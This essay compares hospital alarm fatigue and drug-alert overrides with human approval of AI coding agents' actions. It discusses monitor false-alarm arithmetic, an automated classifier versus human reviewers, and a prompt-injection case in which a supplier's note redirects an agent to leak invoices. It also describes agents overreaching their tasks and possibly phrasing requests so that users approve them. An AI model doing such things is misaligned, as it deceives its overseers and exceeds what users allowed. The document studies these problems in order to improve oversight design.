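Judging by the operating room observations, intensive care has far more alarms than anyone can follow. *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) includes a study that Görges and two colleagues first published in 2009. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of 22 patients on ventilators and recorded 1,214 alarms, about six an hour for each patient. The researchers counted an alarm as effective if qualified staff acted on it within five minutes of its end, and only 23% were. Nobody qualified came for another 36%, and for the remaining 41% someone qualified was present, or silenced the alarm from the nursing station, but took no other action.

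Most of the effective alarms concerned equipment, such as an infusion pump that needed restarting. Staff did something for the patient, such as clearing an airway or changing a drug dose, after only 5% of all alarms. Responses also varied widely by type of alarm, with staff acting on 83% of infusion pump alarms but only about 5% of those from the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. This comparison slightly favors the pumps, because their alarms always continued until someone dealt with them, whereas many others stopped by themselves.

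An alarm that leads to no action may still be useful, since a nurse may check the patient and rightly decide to do nothing. Siebig, Kuhls and Imhoff (2010) measured clinical relevance instead and reached a similar result. In *Intensive care unit alarms*, they found that 15% of cardiovascular alarms in intensive care were clinically relevant.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Better detectors would help, but even a good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones when the event it looks for is rare.

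Suppose that a monitor checks 100,000 actions by AI agents, of which 100 are dangerous. It flags 95% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. All these numbers are assumptions. The monitor then raises 95 true alarms. It also raises 4,995 false ones, because 5% of 99,900 harmless actions is a large number. The share of alarms that are true is

true alarms / all alarms = 95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

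A reviewer would have to check more than 50 alarms, on average, to find one dangerous action. At two minutes each, the 5,090 alarms would take about 170 hours. After a few hundred false alarms, the reviewer may start dismissing them without examining them. This habituation, in which people pay less attention to a repeated and usually harmless signal, can make the monitor and reviewer together perform much worse than the monitor's 95%.

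Even if a monitor caught all 100 dangerous actions, 98% of its alarms would still be false. To make half of the alarms true, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%, which usually means raising the alarm threshold and missing more dangerous actions.

It may be easier to check only the kinds of actions that are more often dangerous. Suppose that 2,000 of the actions can delete data or send something outside the company, and that these include 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. If the monitor checks only these, the reviewer has about 181 alarms to read instead of 5,090, and nearly half of them, about 86, are true. However, the monitor catches nine or ten fewer dangerous actions, so the company needs some other protection against those.

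The same arithmetic applies to warnings in clinical order entry and to staff who monitor many operating rooms at once from an anesthesia control tower.

### Waiting before the alarm sounds

Many false alarms in intensive care are short. A patient coughs or a nurse moves a sensor, and the reading returns to normal within seconds. In Görges's data, the median alarm lasted 17 seconds, and a third of alarms ended while no one from the care team was in the room.

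A simple remedy may be to sound the alarm only if the abnormal reading persists. Görges calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed about half of the alarms that led to no action, and a 19-second delay about two-thirds. If the system could also recognize when staff were washing or turning the patient or clearing the airway, the number of such alarms would fall from 934 to 274. These figures are based on recorded alarms, and the study didn't test how the delay would affect nurses or patients in practice.

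When an alarm is real, the delay reduces the time left to respond. In the example from the previous section, harm followed 120 seconds after the first sign of trouble, and the median response took 110 seconds. A delay of 19 seconds leaves 101 seconds to respond, which lowers the chance of acting in time from 59% to about 42%. With ten minutes available, the same delay would make almost no difference.

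If the delay leads staff to trust the remaining alarms more and respond faster, they may make up the lost seconds. In the example, the median response would have to fall by about 17 seconds, from 110 to 93, to bring the chance back to 59%. Only a trial of the delay could show whether nurses would speed up by that much.

Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, suggested that the delay might be safe if alarms still sounded at once for certain events, such as asystole (the heart's electrical activity stops) and apnea (the patient stops breathing). This is sensible because it sets the delay by how quickly each condition causes harm. A single delay would be too long for a stopped heart and perhaps needlessly short for a slightly low oxygen reading.

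Designers also have to add up the delays between the patient and the person who responds. *Vital sign monitoring with continuous pulse oximetry and wireless clinical notification* describes a trial on surgical wards in which the bedside alarm waited 15 seconds and the message to the nurse's pager waited another 15. The nurse was notified 30 seconds after a problem began and then still had to reach the patient. That delay was probably worth accepting on these wards, since nurses otherwise checked vital signs only every four hours.

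### Warning before anything has gone wrong

Delaying an alarm makes it more believable but leaves less time to act. A predictive alarm is meant to gain time by warning before the harmful condition exists. A well-studied example from anesthesia is the Hypotension Prediction Index, a machine-learning product developed by Edwards Lifesciences. It analyzes the shape of the arterial blood pressure wave and produces a number from 0 to 100. A high number means that the patient's mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is likely to fall below 65 millimeters of mercury (mmHg) within minutes. Low pressure during surgery is associated with damage to the kidneys and heart, and an anesthesiologist can treat it with fluids or drugs.

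*Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (Wijnberge et al., 2020), the first randomized trial of the system, assigned 68 patients in Amsterdam to care guided by its warnings or to standard care. Among the 60 who completed the trial, the median time with low blood pressure was 8 minutes in the guided group and about 33 minutes in the standard group. But anesthesiologists in the guided group also had a protocol for treating patients early, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the predictions rather than from earlier treatment.

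A larger trial the same year, *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery* (Maheshwari et al., 2020), found no benefit in 214 patients. A measure combining the depth and duration of low blood pressure had the same median in both groups, 0.14 mmHg. Clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. The researchers suspected that the warnings came too late, the treatment instructions were too complicated, or clinicians ignored the alerts. Among only the episodes in which someone intervened, guidance was associated with less low blood pressure. That comparison is weaker than the randomized one because clinicians chose when to intervene, but it fits the idea that a prediction helps only if a person acts on it.

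Critics doubt that the index predicts much at all. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias*, examined how its developers had tested it. The developers compared moments shortly before an episode of low pressure with calm periods, when pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. They left out times when pressure hovered between 65 and 75 without falling further. In the selected data, a pressure of 70 was therefore always followed by an episode, so the current reading was enough to predict one. In a real operation, pressure may stay at 70 for a long time. If the index mostly restates the current pressure, an ordinary alarm set at a little over 70 mmHg would give much the same warning.

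Davies and colleagues (2024), who included employees of the manufacturer, replied with *Comparison of Differences in Cohort (Forwards) and Case Control (Backwards) Methodological Approaches for Validation of the Hypotension Prediction Index*. They ran the test forwards, taking measurements as they came, including those in the awkward range, and checking what happened next. The index still predicted low pressure well, and somewhat better than the current pressure did, which answers part of the criticism. However, the current pressure was also a good predictor, and a modest statistical advantage does not establish that the index gives an anesthesiologist useful extra minutes. To show that, a trial would have to compare the index with a simple pressure alarm set at a higher threshold, using the same treatment protocol in both groups.

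Evidence on patients' health outcomes is also discouraging so far. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor et al., 2025) randomized 917 patients in Spain. Moderate or severe kidney injury affected about 6% of those treated using the index and 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

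## Asking for approval before each action

Clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the Hypotension Prediction Index's alerts, and the operation went on regardless. An approval request is harder to ignore because the machine waits for an answer. People can usually take as long as they like to decide whether to intervene, but they agree to most requests, often without reading them, mainly because most requests are harmless.

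Suppose that an AI agent asks for permission 1,000 times, that one of these requests is dangerous, and that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. A user who reads every request spends more than five and a half hours to find the dangerous one. Approving everything at a glance saves most of that time and is the right decision 999 times. Because nothing goes wrong those 999 times, the user has no reason to slow down before the dangerous request. Billings warned that a pilot's consent must not become perfunctory, but under these conditions even a sensible person's consent is likely to become so.

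### Drug warnings that clinicians override

Hospitals have long had this problem. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, the ordering software may show a soft stop, a warning that the doctor can dismiss without anyone else's approval. If the doctor keeps the order anyway, researchers count it as an override.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and found an override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. Hospitals differ in which warnings they switch on, so neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital.

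An override can be the right decision. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years, or may plan extra blood tests. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In many of them, pharmacists or physicians later checked the patients' records to judge whether the override was justified.

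| Type of warning | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The ranges are very wide, partly because the studies covered different hospitals and used different criteria. Still, the table suggests that the types of warning need different remedies. Most overrides of allergy warnings were justified, so hospitals could probably remove many of those warnings. Overrides of warnings about kidney function or older patients were often mistakes, so removing those warnings would take away protection that patients need.

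*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how unnecessary warnings can also lead to habituation. The reasons clinicians give for overriding warnings do little to show whether this has happened. One of the most common is "will monitor", which a doctor can select whether or not they have thought carefully about the warning.

As a rough calculation, suppose that clinicians override 80 of 100 warnings and that 70% of those overrides are appropriate. They then rightly dismiss 56 warnings, wrongly dismiss 24 and accept 20. Even if all 20 accepted warnings were justified, clinicians would have heeded fewer than half of the 44 warnings that deserved attention.

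There is also little evidence that drug interaction warnings benefit patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, with about 43,000 patients in total. Warnings modestly changed what clinicians prescribed. They did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful reduction.

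### Demanding an answer

One remedy is to make the warning harder to dismiss. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Taking warfarin with a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) such as ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about prescribing warfarin with an NSAID. The control group received a commercial product's passive warning, which required no response. According to the registry record reproduced in MedPath's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the other group's customized warning required prescribers to pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it, and the researchers expected this to make them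 significantly less likely to prescribe the combination.

It did not. Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the customized warnings (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). After statistical adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customized warning, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16. The trial therefore can't exclude a moderate benefit or a considerable harm, but it gives no reason to think that the extra step helped. A clinician who has already decided on the prescription can supply a reason in seconds without reconsidering it. (A near-total block on a different warfarin combination did change many more orders, but at a cost to some patients, as the next section explains.)

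For some mistakes, giving people information without interrupting them can work better. In 2019 Horng and colleagues described an emergency department where several clinicians could order tests for the same patient and sometimes ordered the same test twice. The department changed its ordering screen to show a red highlight around the checkbox of anything already ordered during the visit, which clinicians didn't have to dismiss. Unintentional duplicate laboratory orders fell by about half and duplicate imaging orders by about 40%, while duplicate drug orders showed no clear change. The study compared periods before and after the change, so its evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's.

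The two studies also dealt with different kinds of mistakes. A clinician who orders a second blood count usually doesn't know about the first, and seeing the red highlight is enough to correct that. A clinician who combines an NSAID with warfarin may know the risk and accept it, or may see no better way to treat the pain, so a cue is less likely to change the decision.

An interruption can also come at a bad time. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes how UCSF put a colored notice at the side of the anesthesiologist's screen instead of a warning that required a response, because such a warning might have appeared during an emergency. However, a notice that people can ignore is a poor safeguard against a fatal dose. Participants in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*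 wanted more critical warnings to be more interruptive. Administrators in that study tended to call an alert successful if it worked as designed or helped the hospital comply with regulations, which can be true even of an alert that everyone overrides. Clinicians asked whether the alert changed treatment.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

AI coding agents pose a similar problem in software development. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and in its manual mode it asks for approval before most actions that might have consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that some users face hundreds of these prompts per session and turn them off. It analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had failed in 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had approved everything in advance,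 and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

Many of those who leave the prompts on don't read them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of them. The sample is small, but one impatient click on that button can remove every later chance to object. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or the need to get on with the work, and that a tool shouldn't treat it as permission to make future decisions for the user.

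Habituation may also affect people who review finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They approved 27.9% of the submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written code did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had apparently not become more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their code and comment less. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not tell whether habituation or better code explained the change.

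### The Claude Code experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous requests. The experimenters planted a dangerous request so that they would know which one people should catch.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about their answers to prompts.

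Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action before it happens. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks an action, Claude tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

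The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command the other missed, and subtraction gives the remaining numbers.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring each command to pass both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have been expected to catch about 16 if their misses were independent of auto mode's. This suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder than average for people to recognize, although six is too few to conclude much more.

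The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. Habituation is the most likely explanation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been quicker to click from the start.

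The experiment's results may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, whereas a developer who might lose a week's work has more reason to read each command. The testers may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the experiment also can't show whether catching a dangerous command makes people watch more closely afterwards. The catch rate in daily use could therefore be well above or below 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to approach that of the automatic check.

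A check also has to let harmless commands through, since one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions included at least one blocked action. This suggests that the check rarely gets in the way, although the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

Data from actual use are consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since 97% of the requests may have been harmless. The users' settings are stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point either turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

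Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and these percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Still, the result makes it less likely that the experiment's finding was an artifact of its test environment.

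### Why people read plans

Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Evidently they do not approve everything it shows them.

A plan differs from a permission prompt in ways that probably matter. It appears once, before the agent has done anything, when the user is still thinking about the task and changes are easy to make. A permission prompt interrupts the user later, perhaps during other work, and refusing it may stall a half-finished task. A plan is also written in ordinary language and describes a purpose, which the user knows better than anyone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents present their requests and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information. Most prompts in products show a raw command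 on a single line, which gives the least.

Rejecting a plan is a normal way to tell the agent to do the work differently, and many rejections must concern taste or efficiency. The 39% therefore doesn't measure the share of dangerous plans that users catch. To learn whether people notice danger in a plan, researchers would have to plant a dangerous one, as the vendor did with commands.

Approving a plan also doesn't determine what the agent does later. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. A plan can't cover everything the agent will come across, such as a document with hidden instructions. If people approve only the plan, something else has to compare each later action with it. An automatic check is well suited to this because people can get bored reading every command.

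### Automatic checks and human review

Anthropic concludes that an automatic check should replace routine prompts, and it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, holds a similar view. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says people who approve agents' actions do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day and to fewer after weeks of false ones. Amazon instead records which person each agent acts for, and that person remains responsible for what the agent does. This gives people a reason to set up their agents carefully, but it can't stop an action already under way.

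Responsibility can also be a problem when people do approve each step. In a statement cited by The Next Web, IBM warns that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", where the person who approved a decision takes the blame for it despite having had little chance of getting it right.

Both companies' arguments are compatible with some human review. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The Claude Code experiment doesn't test that advice, because an engineer reviewing a rare change to their own company's database is in a very different position from a tester reviewing the fifty-first command of the day. But the experiment does suggest that if the important request looks like the 50 before it, the engineer may well treat it the same way.

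Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts the case against constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of its safety. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. An automatic check can also be deceived, so a company that relies on one needs further protection.

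Others hope to keep human approval by making requests rarer and more informative. Some evidence from medicine supports this. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that had removed unimportant drug interaction warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining warnings, about twice the share that O'Sullivan's pooled figure implies. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians at another health system accepted 63% of warnings (1,479 of 2,361) about painkillers that were unsuitable for a patient's genes. These warnings described the clinical effect and offered a suitable alternative. They also removed the unsuitable drug by default, which made accepting easy, so the high rate may reflect convenience as well as thought.

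People can also do much better than 13.6% when they approve an agent's actions one by one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying access to an airport lounge or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

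The conditions were favorable to careful review. The requests were in plain language, and participants had little time to form a habit of approving them because there were only 18 and more than a third deserved a refusal. Whether some actions were overreach was also a matter of opinion. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were traveling.

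Yan also tested two ways of asking less often, and neither improved protection. In one group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Users blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than people who saw all 18 requests. In another group, participants first wrote rules for actions like spending money or deleting files, stating whether the assistant should always do them, never do them or ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that came up. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study doesn't establish the cause. Reducing the number of requests may prevent fatigue over a long day, but Yan's results suggest that it does little to help people judge the requests that remain.

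### What a request must show

A person can judge a request only if it contains the facts that would make them refuse, and many requests leave these out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of an approval request to run a setup script with a short, familiar command. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The request should state the effect of the action, such as which files it will change or delete.

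Sometimes even a precise description of the next step isn't enough for a reviewer to spot a problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that is supposed to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the individual invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer would have to know what went into the file to see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

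The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
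| Also the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organizing them around the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, though the effect could have been zero, and volunteers decided faster than when they read the log. Even with the best version, they approved about one unsafe request in four and refused slightly more of the harmless ones. Each decision also took about twice as long as with the short description. That is tolerable for a few requests a day but not for hundreds, so informative requests are practical only if something else handles the routine ones first.

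A request should also identify the recipient, the account, and whether any database involved is a test copy or the one customers use. These details should come from a record of what the software is about to do. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent might subtly nudge its user towards approval. It could do this by describing its action in reassuring terms. The system that Hossain and colleagues designed therefore never relies on the agent's description, and it checks again if the details change after the person has approved them.

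An approval request deserves more care when nobody can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show directly whether the action can be undone. If someone had had to approve the PocketOS deletion, they might have learned little from the command alone. A better request would have said that the command would erase the production database and its backups, that this might be impossible to reverse, and that routine work of this kind doesn't normally delete anything.

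The last of these facts, how the action differs from routine, is easy to leave out, and research on pilots shows why it matters. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) studied the kind of approval design that Billings had described. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried out a sound instruction in an inappropriate way.

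The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the automation carried out a sound instruction badly, and they were most likely to miss the problem when it did more than they expected. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular displays to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. For example, when a pilot enters a different runway for landing, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits programmed for the approach. Pilots who check only that the new runway appears can miss the deletion.

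People who approve an agent's actions may likewise look for what they asked for, find it, and agree to whatever else comes with it. An approval request can counter this by separating out anything that goes beyond the instruction or has not happened before in similar tasks, but it also has to make that part easy to notice. In one simulator study that Olson cites, the information pilots needed to detect an error was on a page crowded with similar-looking numbers, and nearly a quarter of those who opened the page missed the error.

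## Hard stops and other deliberate friction

Some of the pilots who missed an error had the right page open. Showing people a fact doesn't ensure that they take it in, so designers sometimes add friction, which is effort or delay meant to make a person think before going on. The mildest forms can be dismissed with one click, and the strongest can't be bypassed.

| Form of friction | What the user has to do | What can go wrong |
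|---|---|---|
| Dismissible warning | Close it, usually with one click | The user closes it unread |
| Typed reason | Enter or select a justification | The user enters whatever the software accepts |
| Re-entry of a key fact | Type, for example, the patient's initials | The user copies them from the screen |
| Forced wait | Wait until the button works | The user thinks about something else |
| Second person | Get a colleague to agree | The colleague is busy, or agrees out of habit |
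| Complete block | Find another way, or give up | The action was right and the block stops it anyway |

The order is approximate, since a two-second wait burdens the user less than typing three facts. The meaning of "hard stop" also varies. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that the prescriber has to respond to, which would include one that requires a typed reason. In the stricter sense, a hard stop is a block that the user cannot pass, or can pass only with someone else's agreement.

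### The warfarin trial

Requiring clinicians to type a reason for combining warfarin with a painkiller made no clear difference. In another trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger intervention for warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In a statement from Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

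The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals into two groups. If a clinician in the first group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, the clinician saw a pop-up message that the system could not process the order. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes two ways past the alert. The clinician could record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or could telephone the pharmacist. Because clinicians could get past the alert in these ways, Penn Medicine calls the design a "nearly hard stop". In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned the clinician about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

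The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds that a clinician would persist were about an eighth as high with the block (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

In the control group, pharmacists telephoned clinicians about the problem, but the clinicians still kept most of their orders. Some of those orders were probably right, since Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. But a colleague who can only advise seems to change far fewer decisions than one whose agreement the clinician needs.

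The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the block group had not promptly received a drug they needed. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, though Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first objected to the trial because it was so sure the block would help that it thought it unethical to leave the control group without one.

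At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block stopped about 85 more than that. There was one known delay for about every 21 additional orders stopped. The trial did not measure how many of those 85 orders would have led to bleeding, so it can't show whether patients were better off overall. David Bates, a physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, was most concerned about delays to the antibiotic, which is the best single drug for some serious infections. He judged that the patients who had to wait for it faced more risk from the delay than from the combination.

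### How the block caused delays

Strom thought that clinicians had probably been distracted while ordering and had never called the pharmacist. Clinicians in the control group must have been distracted too, but their patients received the drug anyway. With the block, a patient did not get the drug until someone remembered the unfinished order. Like an approval design, the block changed what happened when nobody did anything further.

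The trial's main measure could not detect this problem. It counted clinicians as giving the desired response if they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, whether they had switched to a safer antibiotic or forgotten the order. A hospital that looked only at the 57.2% would have concluded that the block was working. Finding the delays required checking whether patients had received the treatment they needed.

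A better way to get past the hard stop might have prevented some of the delays. The on-screen exception covered preventing one kind of pneumonia but not treating an active infection, which is usually more urgent. A second option for active infections would have taken seconds to select. If a single dose of the combination carries little risk, the system could also have released the first dose and held the rest until a pharmacist had reviewed the order.

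Hospitals could also make someone else responsible for the unfinished order. The hospitals in the trial later returned to a system in which ordering both drugs triggers a call from a pharmacist. This avoids the delays but probably loses most of the block's effect, because the order stands unless the clinician changes it. As a compromise, the system could hold the order and send it to a pharmacist, who would have to settle it within, say, 30 minutes. If the pharmacist didn't, it would go to a senior doctor. The trial tested none of these alternatives, and Strom said only that a less complicated process might reduce the risk.

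If a block is too easy to override, clinicians may start overriding it for every order. Hospitals can discourage this without slowing the override by recording each use and having someone review the records the next day. If most of the overrides were justified, the block is stopping too many legitimate orders and needs a narrower rule.

### Results from other hard stops

Most hard stops described in published studies did better than the one in the warfarin trial. In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 studies and found that care processes and patients' outcomes each improved in roughly 80 to 90% of the studies that measured them. Hospitals may be less inclined to publish failures, so these percentages are probably somewhat too high.

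Only four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops. Hard stops did better in three, and the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, found no difference. Bresnick's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that none compared how often the two designs led to adverse events. The review therefore gives fairly good reason to think that hard stops change behavior more than soft stops do, but it doesn't show that they are safer.

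Some users found ways around the blocks. In one study, clinicians avoided a note template because it required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another, clinicians appeared to enter false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Doctors in a third study clicked the fastest way through a compulsory pain assessment even when this produced contradictory records. False data may do more damage than missing data, because the next clinician may rely on it. Users accepted hard stops more readily when designers had involved them and kept revising the design, or when the blocks rarely appeared.

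A block is also safer when a wrongly stopped action can wait. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes a hard stop on unnecessary tests for a bacterial gut infection. The hard stop reduced testing, and the hospital received no reports of harm from delayed tests. The infection causes only 10–20% of diarrhea in hospital patients, so most patients lose little if they aren't tested. But a three-day wait for an antibiotic could seriously harm someone who already has a serious infection.

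Other blocks have inconvenienced users without measurable benefit. In 2016, US government safety guidance recommended that hospital software let a clinician open only one patient's record at a time, to prevent orders for the wrong patient. A later trial randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to this limit or to a maximum of four open records. Columbia University Irving Medical Center, where the trial's lead researcher works, reports similar error rates in the two groups, about 90 per 100,000 ordering sessions.

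The limit also created new risks. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that clinicians got around the limit by using a colleague's log-in or giving orders orally. An order under someone else's name may be harder to trace and correct than one in the wrong record. The updated guidance no longer recommends the limit.

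### Confirming the patient's identity

Smaller amounts of friction have worked better against wrong-patient orders. Such orders are hard to study because clinicians seldom report them. Columbia University's *Our Impact* says that voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year in an average hospital. Researchers led by Jason Adelman therefore looked for a typical trace of the mistake in the ordering software's records. Their retract-and-reorder measure counts every case in which a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes of placing it and then places the same order for a different patient within the next ten.

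Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked the measure by asking clinicians about such events shortly afterwards. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%) were real wrong-patient orders. Using this method, they estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in one year.

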